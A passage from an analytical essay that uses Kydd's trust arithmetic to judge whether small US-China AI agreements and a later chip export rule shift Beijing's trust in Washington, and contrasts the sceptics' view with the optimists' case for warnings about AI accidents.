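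Sceptics reply that a government seeking domination could easily have accepted all of these agreements, since even a hostile state wants to know about a rogue AI system. Kydd's arithmetic illustrates how little such steps prove. Suppose Beijing starts with a trust of 0.30 in Washington and treats the Lima statement, the May protocol, the dialogue, the channel and the Shenzhen understanding as five of the easy steps in the earlier example. Even if each counts as separate evidence, Beijing's trust rises only to about 0.44, well below the two-thirds needed for restraint.

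If half of friendly governments and nine in ten hostile ones would have issued the chip rule that follows, it lowers Beijing's trust back to 0.30, cancelling the gains from two years of small agreements. These percentages are invented, and a Chinese official might think a friendly Washington quite likely to protect its chips, in which case the rule would do less damage. But the five agreements raise trust so little that almost any serious unfriendly act would outweigh them.

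The sceptics are more convincing about trust. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, still expected no substantive change from summits. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Optimists have a stronger case about accidents, because a warning is useful even between governments that distrust each other. Each side would learn more about the other from an alert about a real failure, or a delay in enforcing the chip rule, than from another statement on human control.
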